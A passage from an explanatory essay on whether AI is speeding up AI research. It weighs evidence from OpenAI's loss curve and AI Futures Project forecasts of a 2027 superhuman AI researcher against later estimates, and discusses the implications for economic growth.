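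The timing also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power in quick succession. Mowshowitz also mentions worries that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into pieces and that the sample of code was small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

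OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, which suggests that Pachocki does not regard the 2026 data as AI's main effect on pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but warns that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and developers reward good results. The sharp fall is good evidence that pretraining could still be improved, but weaker evidence that AI found the improvements.

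### Forecasts of 2027 and 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

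They tried several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to paths that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Most of these methods rely on data from the same company over the same few months, so the dates do not independently confirm one another.

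Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The loop may be stronger than they thought, or the estimate of 1.7 may be too high, especially as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. A forecaster who trusted the old model at all should expect the true speed-up to be somewhere between that model's forecast and 1.7. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong, which is a reason to be careful with its new dates.

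Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same public evidence but expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of a self-sustaining software explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil accepts that AI can speed up research, but thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely that better AI could keep getting more out of a fixed stock of chips and human data through many orders of magnitude.

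A doubled pace at one company shows that AI can help a lot while chips, staff and data are still growing. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if only the software improved. But a 10–20% chance within three years is high for something so consequential, and far higher than the history of electricity would suggest.

### Faster research and faster growth

Explosive improvement in AI software would not necessarily cause explosive economic growth. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will transform the world soon after. Someone can accept the first two and still expect offices, factories and laws to change slowly.

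Suppose a software explosion made all cognitive work free within five years. Under Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity, weak links elsewhere in the economy would limit the total gain in output to 19% to 78%, depending on how many people could move to other work. That would add roughly 4 to 12 percentage points to annual growth for five years, which would be extraordinary but well below 30%. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would also have to speed up the design and construction of robots, power stations and chip factories.

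In a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, as Tadepalli describes it, AI is one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop, and advances in one sector help the others. Growth could then accelerate even if AI software could not sustain an explosion on its own, since better AI would lead to more chips as well as better programs. This loop would be slower than one made only of software because it requires building factories.

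A software explosion could also bring the economic effects forward without making them more sudden. If highly capable AI arrived in 2028 instead of 2040, and firms still took ten years to reorganise, the gains would come in 2038 instead of 2050. The history of electricity would still be a good guide to the delay.

### Results that would count against each side

People who expect a software explosion should become less confident if AI gives researchers more and more help but progress doesn't speed up any further. Suppose Anthropic's staff reported a 50-fold speed-up next year, up from 12-fold, and capabilities were still improving at only twice the old rate. Either the reports would be wrong, or harder ideas and scarce experiments would be offsetting nearly all the extra work. If OpenAI's loss went back to falling at its old, slow rate, that would also support the view that the company had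 been using up a backlog.

If the pace doubled again at a company that had already adopted reasoning training, without a matching increase in chips, Erdil and Thorstad would have more trouble explaining it. Davidson's measure would be a more direct test. If, for several years, new methods compared at a fixed scale improved efficiency faster than research effort grew, returns would be above 1, and the case for diminishing returns would depend on a future slowdown.

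The AI Futures Project has also made a forecast that could soon prove wrong. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and companies have not deliberately slowed down, its present view will look much too fast. Missing by one year would be only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's broader position, which allows for 2028 or 2029, and weak evidence for a date like 2040.

None of these results would directly show what happens to economic growth. If world output were still growing at 3% a year several years after companies had fully automated AI research, electricity would have been a good reference class for the economy, even though it had failed completely as one for AI research.
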